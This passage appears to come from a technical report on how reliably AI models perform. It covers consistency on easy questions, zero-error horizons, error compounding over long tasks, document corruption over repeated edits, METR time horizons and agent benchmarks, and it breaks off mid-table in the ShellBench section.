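Small differences between models may be due to chance. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes how the researchers estimated the uncertainty. They drew families of related questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this 10,000 times. They drew whole families because a model that fails one question is more likely to fail its variants. The test has only 136 families, so the margin of error is fairly wide. For a score of 92.4%, it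 is about 4.5 percentage points either way, based on a rough calculation that treats each family as either passed or failed.

### How people do on the same questions

The questions are easy for people. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models therefore did better on one attempt than the average rater. If the 90.8% covers only the questions in the final test, then for about 37% of the original questions, one of the four raters answered incorrectly.

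Some of these mistakes may come from raters who were hurrying, and some from questions that are harder than they look. Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete, which is a looser standard than requiring that nearly every adult can complete them.

A single-attempt average does not show how people would score on whole families. If the raters' mistakes were random and the variants were as hard as the originals, people would get all 16 answers right in only about 21% of families. If the same people got the same questions wrong every time, the figure could be as high as 90.8%. Repeated mistakes seem more likely when someone misunderstands a puzzle, and random ones when their attention slips. *Humanity's First Exam* is therefore good evidence that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but weak evidence that they are less consistent than people.

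### Errors of vision

About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the error rate on image questions was at least about twice the rate on text questions. More reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

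An agent that reads only text should therefore fail in this way less often than the headline scores suggest. An agent that works from screenshots is more likely to fail this way, because it has to judge where a button is and which row of a table a number belongs to.

Withholding tools probably matters most for image questions. A model that can run code could enlarge part of a picture before counting the objects in it, and might make fewer mistakes. The scores measure how well a model answers directly, which is how many people use chatbots, but they may understate how well the same model can do with good tools.

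### Questions chosen because models fail them

Kelly and colleagues selected questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary sample of easy questions. They started with a pilot set of 500 questions from social media posts, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams. They used these to identify 23 skills, such as counting objects or following a strict formatting rule, then wrote new questions for each skill.

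A new question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, all available in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. These steps produced 321 original questions, and the final test has 136 families.

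A question passed the model filter if at least one of 20 answers was wrong. A question that all five models had a 97% chance of answering correctly would still pass about 46% of the time. The filter therefore kept many questions that models usually get right, but removed most of those they almost never get wrong.

The selection may also affect the ranking. The panel had two models each from Google and Anthropic but only one from OpenAI, so the test may contain more questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong. This could give OpenAI's newer models a slight advantage, though probably not enough to explain the 12-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

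The gap between scores for single answers and scores for whole families is harder to explain by how the questions were selected. Choosing difficult questions lowers both scores, but it does not make a model answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

Mistakes in the answer key can also explain why a model scores just below 100%. If 2% of a test's listed answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will score about 98%. In 2025 Vendrow and colleagues cleaned fifteen existing benchmarks to remove such mistakes, and models still failed some of the questions. Wrong keys can therefore account for some apparent failures on older tests, but not all. The original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are unlikely to have wrong keys because at least three raters independently arrived at each listed answer.

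### The zero-error horizon

Another way to avoid hand-picked questions is to test every problem of one type, starting with the smallest. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, uses this approach to measure what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes at all. In symbols,

ZEH = max{n : T_n ⊆ C}

where T_n is the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly when the decoder always takes the most probable token. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. For a string of characters, it is the length.

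Sato measured the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, on four tasks. One was parity, which means deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s. Another was checking whether brackets are balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A third was graph colouring, which means finding the fewest colours for a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour.

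| Task | Horizon | A problem it failed at the next size | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | 4 | 11000 | Even | Odd |
| Balanced brackets | 10 | A nested string of 11 brackets | Not balanced | Balanced |
| Graph colouring | 4 | Five points joined by four lines | 2 colours | 3 colours |

The bracket error is striking because a string with an odd number of brackets cannot be balanced. Anyone can check these problems by hand, so wrong answer keys are not a concern.

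The horizon differs from average accuracy. GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126. If 127 × 82 were its only error among the 16,129 multiplications up to 127 × 127, its accuracy would be 99.99%, and a random sample of 100 problems would almost certainly miss the error. But the horizon doesn't measure how often the model fails beyond it. A model that fails half of all longer strings and a model that fails only the string 11000 would both have a parity horizon of 4.

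Sato's results for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, show that the two measures can diverge. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) both got 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The version with 1.5 billion parameters was less accurate overall than one twice its size but had a longer horizon, 20 compared with 15. It first failed on 1 × 21, answering 42.

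A single mistake can lower the horizon drastically. If a model with a horizon of 100 is updated and the new version gets one problem of size 10 wrong, its horizon drops to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful for a safety alarm, but it makes the horizon a poor measure for ranking models. The horizon also depends on how the request is worded. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five ways of asking for the same product. For critical uses, Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result.

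### What the "answer only" prompt and the ban on tools change

Sato's multiplication prompt requires the model to reply with only the integer. This makes the task much harder because the model has to do mental arithmetic, without writing out intermediate steps in its answer. Most adults would need pen and paper for 127 × 82, so the task is not simple under this restriction. Finding the parity of 11000, however, is simple even without writing anything down.

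The prompt does not fully explain the bracket error. In January 2026, Sato also tried bracket strings in the web version of GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, and it often got them wrong. He gives no failure rate, so these trials show only that reasoning did not always prevent the error.

Sato acknowledges that a model with a calculator could have an unlimited multiplication horizon. He excluded tools to measure the model itself, and argues that they would not remove every risk, because a model may skip the tool call for a small calculation or mishandle the result. The limit of 126 is therefore relevant mainly to agents that do small calculations themselves while reasoning about something else, rather than always using a calculator.

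Tokenization is another reason for caution in judging reasoning from these failures, because a model may receive a row of brackets as a few chunks of different lengths. To count the brackets, it must have learned how many each chunk contains, whereas a person sees each bracket separately. Tokenization may explain some of the failures on brackets and parity, which would then be weak evidence of poor reasoning in general, though they still matter to a user who needs the right count.

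### Easy tasks generated by computer

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 on four kinds of problems: counting words or letters, evaluating logical statements, solving arithmetic word problems and planning trips. The researchers wrote programs to generate new problems of each kind, and could lengthen a problem without making any individual step harder.

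The next table shows some of the counting results. Each figure is the pass@5 over 20 problems, so a model got credit for a problem if any of its five attempts was right. A model's accuracy on a single attempt cannot be higher than these figures and may be much lower.

| Model | One word, shorter text | Six words, longer text | One letter, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 100% | 95% | 100% |
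| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 95% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning off) | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 25% | 15% |

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 did far better than the rest, but the other two reasoning models did no better overall than models without reasoning.

Not all of these tasks are simple. Counting one word in a short paragraph is, and every model in the table scored at least 95% on it. But most people would need more than a minute to count six different words in a longer text, and some would lose track. Malek and colleagues describe their tasks as easy but possibly tedious for people. They attribute many of the failures to small errors accumulating over many steps and to models overlooking relevant details in long texts. Even o1 scored below 40% when it had to count three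 or more words in much longer paragraphs.

Token splitting plausibly explains the poor letter-counting scores, because models receive tokens rather than individual letters. It is less convincing as an explanation for the word-counting errors, since most common English words are single tokens. The models that miscounted six words must have had some other difficulty.

Malek and colleagues found that models often guessed on the logic problems, which involved choosing which of four options made a long statement true. The models looked for a quick reason to eliminate some options instead of working through the whole statement. This worked on small problems but not on large ones, so a high score on short logic questions can reflect a shortcut that fails on longer statements.

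### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues also took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions.

One of the original problems involves an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

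The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, so the difference in number between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to become maroon, the purple and yellow groups must both reach zero, which is possible only if the difference between them was a multiple of three at the start. The same is true for any other pair of colours, and none of the starting differences (2, 2 and 4) is a multiple of three.

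The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet one of the 15 yellow ones. After those 15 meetings, all 47 chameleons are maroon, so the answer is yes.

Models often reused steps from the solution to the harder puzzle, which the researchers call "reasoning delirium". This fits the earlier finding by McCoy and colleagues that models are biased towards familiar text. Making a task easier can therefore make a model less accurate if the easy version closely resembles a famous hard one.

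Unpuzzles could be seen as trick questions, since a person who knows the chameleon puzzle might also answer "no" without noticing the new number. To test whether the models could do the underlying reasoning, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a different setting. The new version of the chameleon problem has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The logic is the same, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. Every model did better on the rewritten versions than on the corresponding unpuzzles.

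The objection is therefore largely correct about what the failures mean. They are good evidence that memorised text can interfere with a model's answer to a simple question, but not that the models lack the logic to answer it. The practical risk is greatest when a request looks standard but differs in one important detail, as when a common contract has one altered clause.

### The same problem with different numbers

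In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem that has no famous version they could confuse it with. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

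The researchers made four versions of the problem by changing only the two numbers, which were never larger than seven. They ran each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts. A model that understands the problem should do about equally well on all four. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 got almost every answer right on one version and almost every answer wrong on another. The pattern was similar whether the model could think through the problem or had to give only the answer.

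The researchers then tested the models on each part of the problem separately. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls are in the family. Models answered these reliably for all the numbers tested. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1, so the models could read the numbers and add one. Their difficulty was in recognising that Alice counts as her brother's sister.

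All four versions used the same wording, so ambiguity cannot explain why a model succeeds with one pair of numbers and fails with another. The possible ambiguity is that Alice and her brother might have different parents and therefore different sisters. The researchers also found large swings in accuracy on a version about friends instead of siblings, which had an added sentence to rule out any ambiguity. Token splitting doesn't explain the failures well either, because the numbers are all single digits and the models handled them well in the other questions.

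Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 had clearly higher average success rates, but their results still varied widely between versions of a question that differed only in their numbers. Although the study appeared in January 2026, these models are from 2024 and early 2025, so it does not show that the newest ones have the same weakness. Its method is still useful, however. *Humanity's First Exam* also compares close variants of a question, and in November 2026 it still found inconsistent answers in every model it tested.

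### How fast models are improving

Models are getting better at simple questions, but how quickly is uncertain. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* states that leading models made "significant progress" on the test over the previous six months, but gives no figures. Part of that progress may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They accepted only questions that the models available in May and June failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones.

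Future scores may be hard to compare with current ones. Google is running a competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If Google adds the winning questions to the test, scores will fall even if no model has got worse. To measure progress, evaluators need to give old and new models the same questions.

Those questions also need to stay secret, because a model trained on a well-known simple question can improve on it without becoming more dependable on others. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Alice problems, and it went from failing them to doing well on all four versions. They also found signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions of the problem published before its release than on newer ones. Google DeepMind has kept 432 of its 544 questions private to prevent developers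 from training models on them, so higher scores on those would be better evidence of real progress than higher scores on the 112 public ones.

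## How success falls as tasks get longer

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake than a short one. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and its chance of getting n steps right is

P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
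|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The calculation is the same as for pass^k when every attempt is equally likely to succeed, except that n is the number of steps in one task.

The rule also gives the number of steps, H, at which success falls to a chosen rate s. Solving pᴴ = s with logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

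If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task falls to 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.5% it takes about 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that scores on short tasks can hide progress, because an improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks tiny on a test of single questions.

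### How the rule's assumptions fail

The rule assumes that errors are independent, but errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent fills in spreadsheets of 100 rows and gets 99% of all rows right. If the errors fall on rows at random, about 37% of the spreadsheets have no errors. If the agent instead misreads the instructions for one spreadsheet in 100 and gets every row in it wrong, 99% of the spreadsheets have no errors.

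The rule also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose a task has 99 steps that always succeed and one that succeeds half the time. The average success rate per step is 99.5%, so the rule predicts that the agent will complete 61% of such tasks, but it actually completes 50%. When steps are independent, any variation in their success rates makes the true completion rate lower than the rule predicts from their average.

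The rule is too pessimistic because it assumes that agents cannot correct mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten errors has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step, so it completes 90.5% of 100-step tasks instead of 36.6%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, reports from transcripts that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, while older ones tended to repeat failed actions. An agent can repair a mistake only if it can undo the step, which is often possible when editing a draft but not when making a payment.

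### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep carrying out simple steps when they are given the plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model needed no outside knowledge and had nothing to plan, so wrong totals were failures of execution. The distinction between planning and execution also matters for puzzles of growing size, where a model may know the method but make mistakes applying it.

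The researchers first tested open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest did the first step almost perfectly. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on each turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The models did worse because their accuracy on each turn fell as the conversation went on.

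This decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the previous answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call "self-conditioning". This is consistent with how models are trained to predict text, because another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors.

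Larger models were more accurate on long tasks, but their own mistakes still made later errors more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors.

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect and were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Or the models may have treated each turn as a fresh problem, since the conversation no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Deleting the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that did not reason, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling those models to check their answers did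 not fully remove the effect.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column below gives the constant accuracy per step that would produce each result under the compounding rule.

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
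| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not complete more than six steps. The task is artificial, though, and an agent with a calculator would not need to do these sums itself. The researchers point out that real agents choose among many possible actions, so keeping accurate running totals is necessary for long tasks but not sufficient.

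### Damage to documents over repeated edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research test that uses a more realistic kind of long task, in which a model edits the same documents again and again. The researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first. One pair asks the model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for each edit.

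Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model received each instruction in a new session, so it saw the current documents but not the earlier conversation. A program for each field then compared the result with the original. For recipes, the program compared the ingredients, steps and tips, and ignored harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

The table shows how closely the edited documents still matched the originals for five of the 19 models. The last column shows what the match would be after 20 edits if every round trip reduced it by the same percentage as the first.

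| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Compounding prediction for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |

The three best models lost 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial would have been a poor way to choose between them.

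Most of the damage was sudden, although the averages make it look gradual. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for about 80% of the total loss, while many other round trips left the documents nearly perfect. The better models made about as many small errors as the weaker ones, but scored higher because their critical failures came later and less often.

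Critical failures were also concentrated in some runs. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip of 13.9% of runs. If that rate had applied independently to every round trip, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55.2% did. Some documents and instructions were probably much harder than others. Most documents also had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the researchers repeated some, and a model that had completed a pair once without a critical failure may have been likely to do so again.

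Sudden damage makes spot checks less useful, because a person who reviews one edit in ten will usually miss the one that did most of the harm. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly altered it, and a wrong figure is harder to notice than a missing row.

Losses depended heavily on the material. Of the 19 models, 17 kept Python code intact, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered its final score from 71.5% to 68.3%, though the harness was basic and a better one might have helped.

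The test lets damage build up over 20 edits without anyone checking the work, which is harsher than most supervised work. It also covers only models from early 2026 or earlier. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, kept only 14.7%, so newer models may well lose less.

### METR's time horizon

Most work does not divide into countable steps, so METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. The length refers to human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

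The tasks in the original suite involved software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR timed people on them and then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

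where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, a 15-minute task has a predicted success rate of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 80%. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to what METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 (59 and 15 minutes). Across the models in the original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They had too few tasks to estimate horizons at very high success rates such as 95% with any confidence.

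The 80% horizon is a weaker measurement than it looks because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very hard tasks also affect its shape on easier ones. METR (2026) explains that a model that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The curve flattens to fit the new successes, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

METR's time-horizon estimates have risen quickly and become less certain. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, is about 12 hours, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show where it would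 start to fail. In May, METR estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but an employer still could not infer from a horizon for checkable software work how long a task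 the agent can handle when success is a matter of judgement.

### The half-life argument

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the compounding rule to METR's data with minutes in place of steps. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, which survival analysis calls a constant hazard rate. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

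P(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which is now also the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The horizon for any success rate s is T50 × ln(s) / ln(0.5). The last column applies this to Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon on METR's older suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes.

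| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 seconds |

Under the rule, the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about six doublings behind. If all horizons double at the same pace, the time between 50% and 99% reliability on tasks of a given length is therefore about six doubling times. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, using the original study's doubling time of seven months. With the more recent doubling time of four months, it would be about two years.

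Ord argued that a constant failure rate fitted the AI results roughly as well as METR's curve and was simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when the rate should be squared.) He suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may combine results from people of different ability.

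Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the rule either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, less than a third of the predicted 93. Part of the shortfall may be noise. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

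Ord now thinks that agents probably have no constant half-life and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, they succeed less often than his rule predicts on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, and more often on longer ones. He bases this on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard survival curve with an extra number for its shape. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower number means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, those shapes would put the 80% horizon between 44 and 82 minutes, still well above 27.

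The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates a business would want. Ord's original rule gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes. A curve of METR's type that passes through the measured 50% and 80% points gives about seven seconds. Neither figure was measured, and a 50% horizon is not a sound basis for deciding how long an agent can work at 99% reliability.

### Why uneven tasks shorten the 80% horizon

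The shortfall could also arise because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Averaging over these tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. For example, the failure rate could be constant within every task, but with a half-life for the agent of 24 minutes on one third of tasks and 11.6 hours on the other two thirds.

| Length of task | Success on the hard third | Success on the easy two thirds | Average |
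|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 46% | 97% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 0% | 75% | 50% |

This imaginary agent has the same 50% and 80% horizons as Claude Opus 4.5. Hard tasks lower its success rate on short work. At lengths where it already fails nearly all the hard tasks, its average success rate falls slowly because only failures on easy tasks can lower it further. The failure rate therefore seems to decline as tasks get longer, although it does not decline within any single task.

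Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can be produced exactly by some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. Failure rates that rise during each task could also produce the same curve. Better data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because the curve records only the average success rate at each task length.

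Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Repeated runs had the same outcome more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

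Zhao's own analysis gives a similar result. For the five leading models in METR's older data, it rejects a failure rate that is constant or falling on average, but this relies on several assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The failure rate may rise during a task, or human time may be an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for a model. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

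*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failure rates rise over long runs, but its figures are hard to interpret. It projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, although 61% compounded over eight steps would be about 2%.

The agreement between runs also affects what a 50% horizon means for a user. An agent with a two-hour horizon could succeed half the time on every two-hour task, like agent A in the earlier example, or always solve half of them and never solve the rest, like agent B. METR's agents are closer to agent B. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A user can therefore learn more about an agent's chances on a particular task from a trial run than from the horizon.

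The time a person needs for a task is a particularly poor guide to how hard models find it when the task is short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks throughout the 2-to-30-minute range could have an 80% horizon almost anywhere in that range, which is another reason not to read much into a figure like 27 minutes.

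### Horizons on real research work

Companies have begun to publish similar figures for their own work, and they are lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours on METR's older suite. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart leads forecasters to overestimate what agents can do in real research. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

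His objection is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as forecasts for office or laboratory work, where goals are often vague and tasks depend on other people. It is a weaker criticism of the measurements. METR timed people on well-defined tasks, while OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take, so the two sets of task lengths may not be comparable.

OpenAI's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than they would if the failure rate were constant. At a constant failure rate, October's 46% success rate would fall to 21% (46% squared) on tasks twice as long, but the agents succeeded in 35% of them. Differences between kinds of work may explain much of this gap. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

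## Agents on everyday work: success once and success every time

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for agents in τ-bench, their 2024 test of customer-service work. The agent must follow a written policy while it talks to a simulated customer, and it can change database records, for instance to issue a refund or move a booking. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

Early scores on the airline tasks are hard to interpret because many of the tasks were faulty. Rabanser and colleagues report that in 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 original tasks. If those errors made a perfect agent fail all 24 tasks, it would have scored only 52%.

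The faults distorted some measures more than others. Rabanser and colleagues found much higher accuracy on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Calibration was also better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct, confident agent look overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, since an agent may fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, and repeated failure counts as consistent.

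### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 current models on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026. They sorted more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants into groups of similar requests. A language model wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 groups, and developers built the tasks from these scenarios. The requests are short and ordinary, but the tasks are not simple ones that an adult could do in a minute. The agent has to find the relevant facts among the files in its workspace (a median of 188), some of which are out of date or contradictory.

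The researchers ran each model in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. They left out one combination of model and harness that did not work without modification, leaving 53,100 attempts. Most tasks have five to 13 criteria. Some criteria concern correctness, and others concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. An attempt passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria.

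Many answers that a user might find useful fail this standard. One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it has a private event that evening. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files behind the decision, which the request asked for.

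The next table shows results for some of the models. The last column is pass^3 divided by accuracy, which gives the chance that two more attempts at a task both succeed after one success.

| Model | Accuracy | All three attempts (pass^3) | Two more successes after one |
|---|---|---|---|
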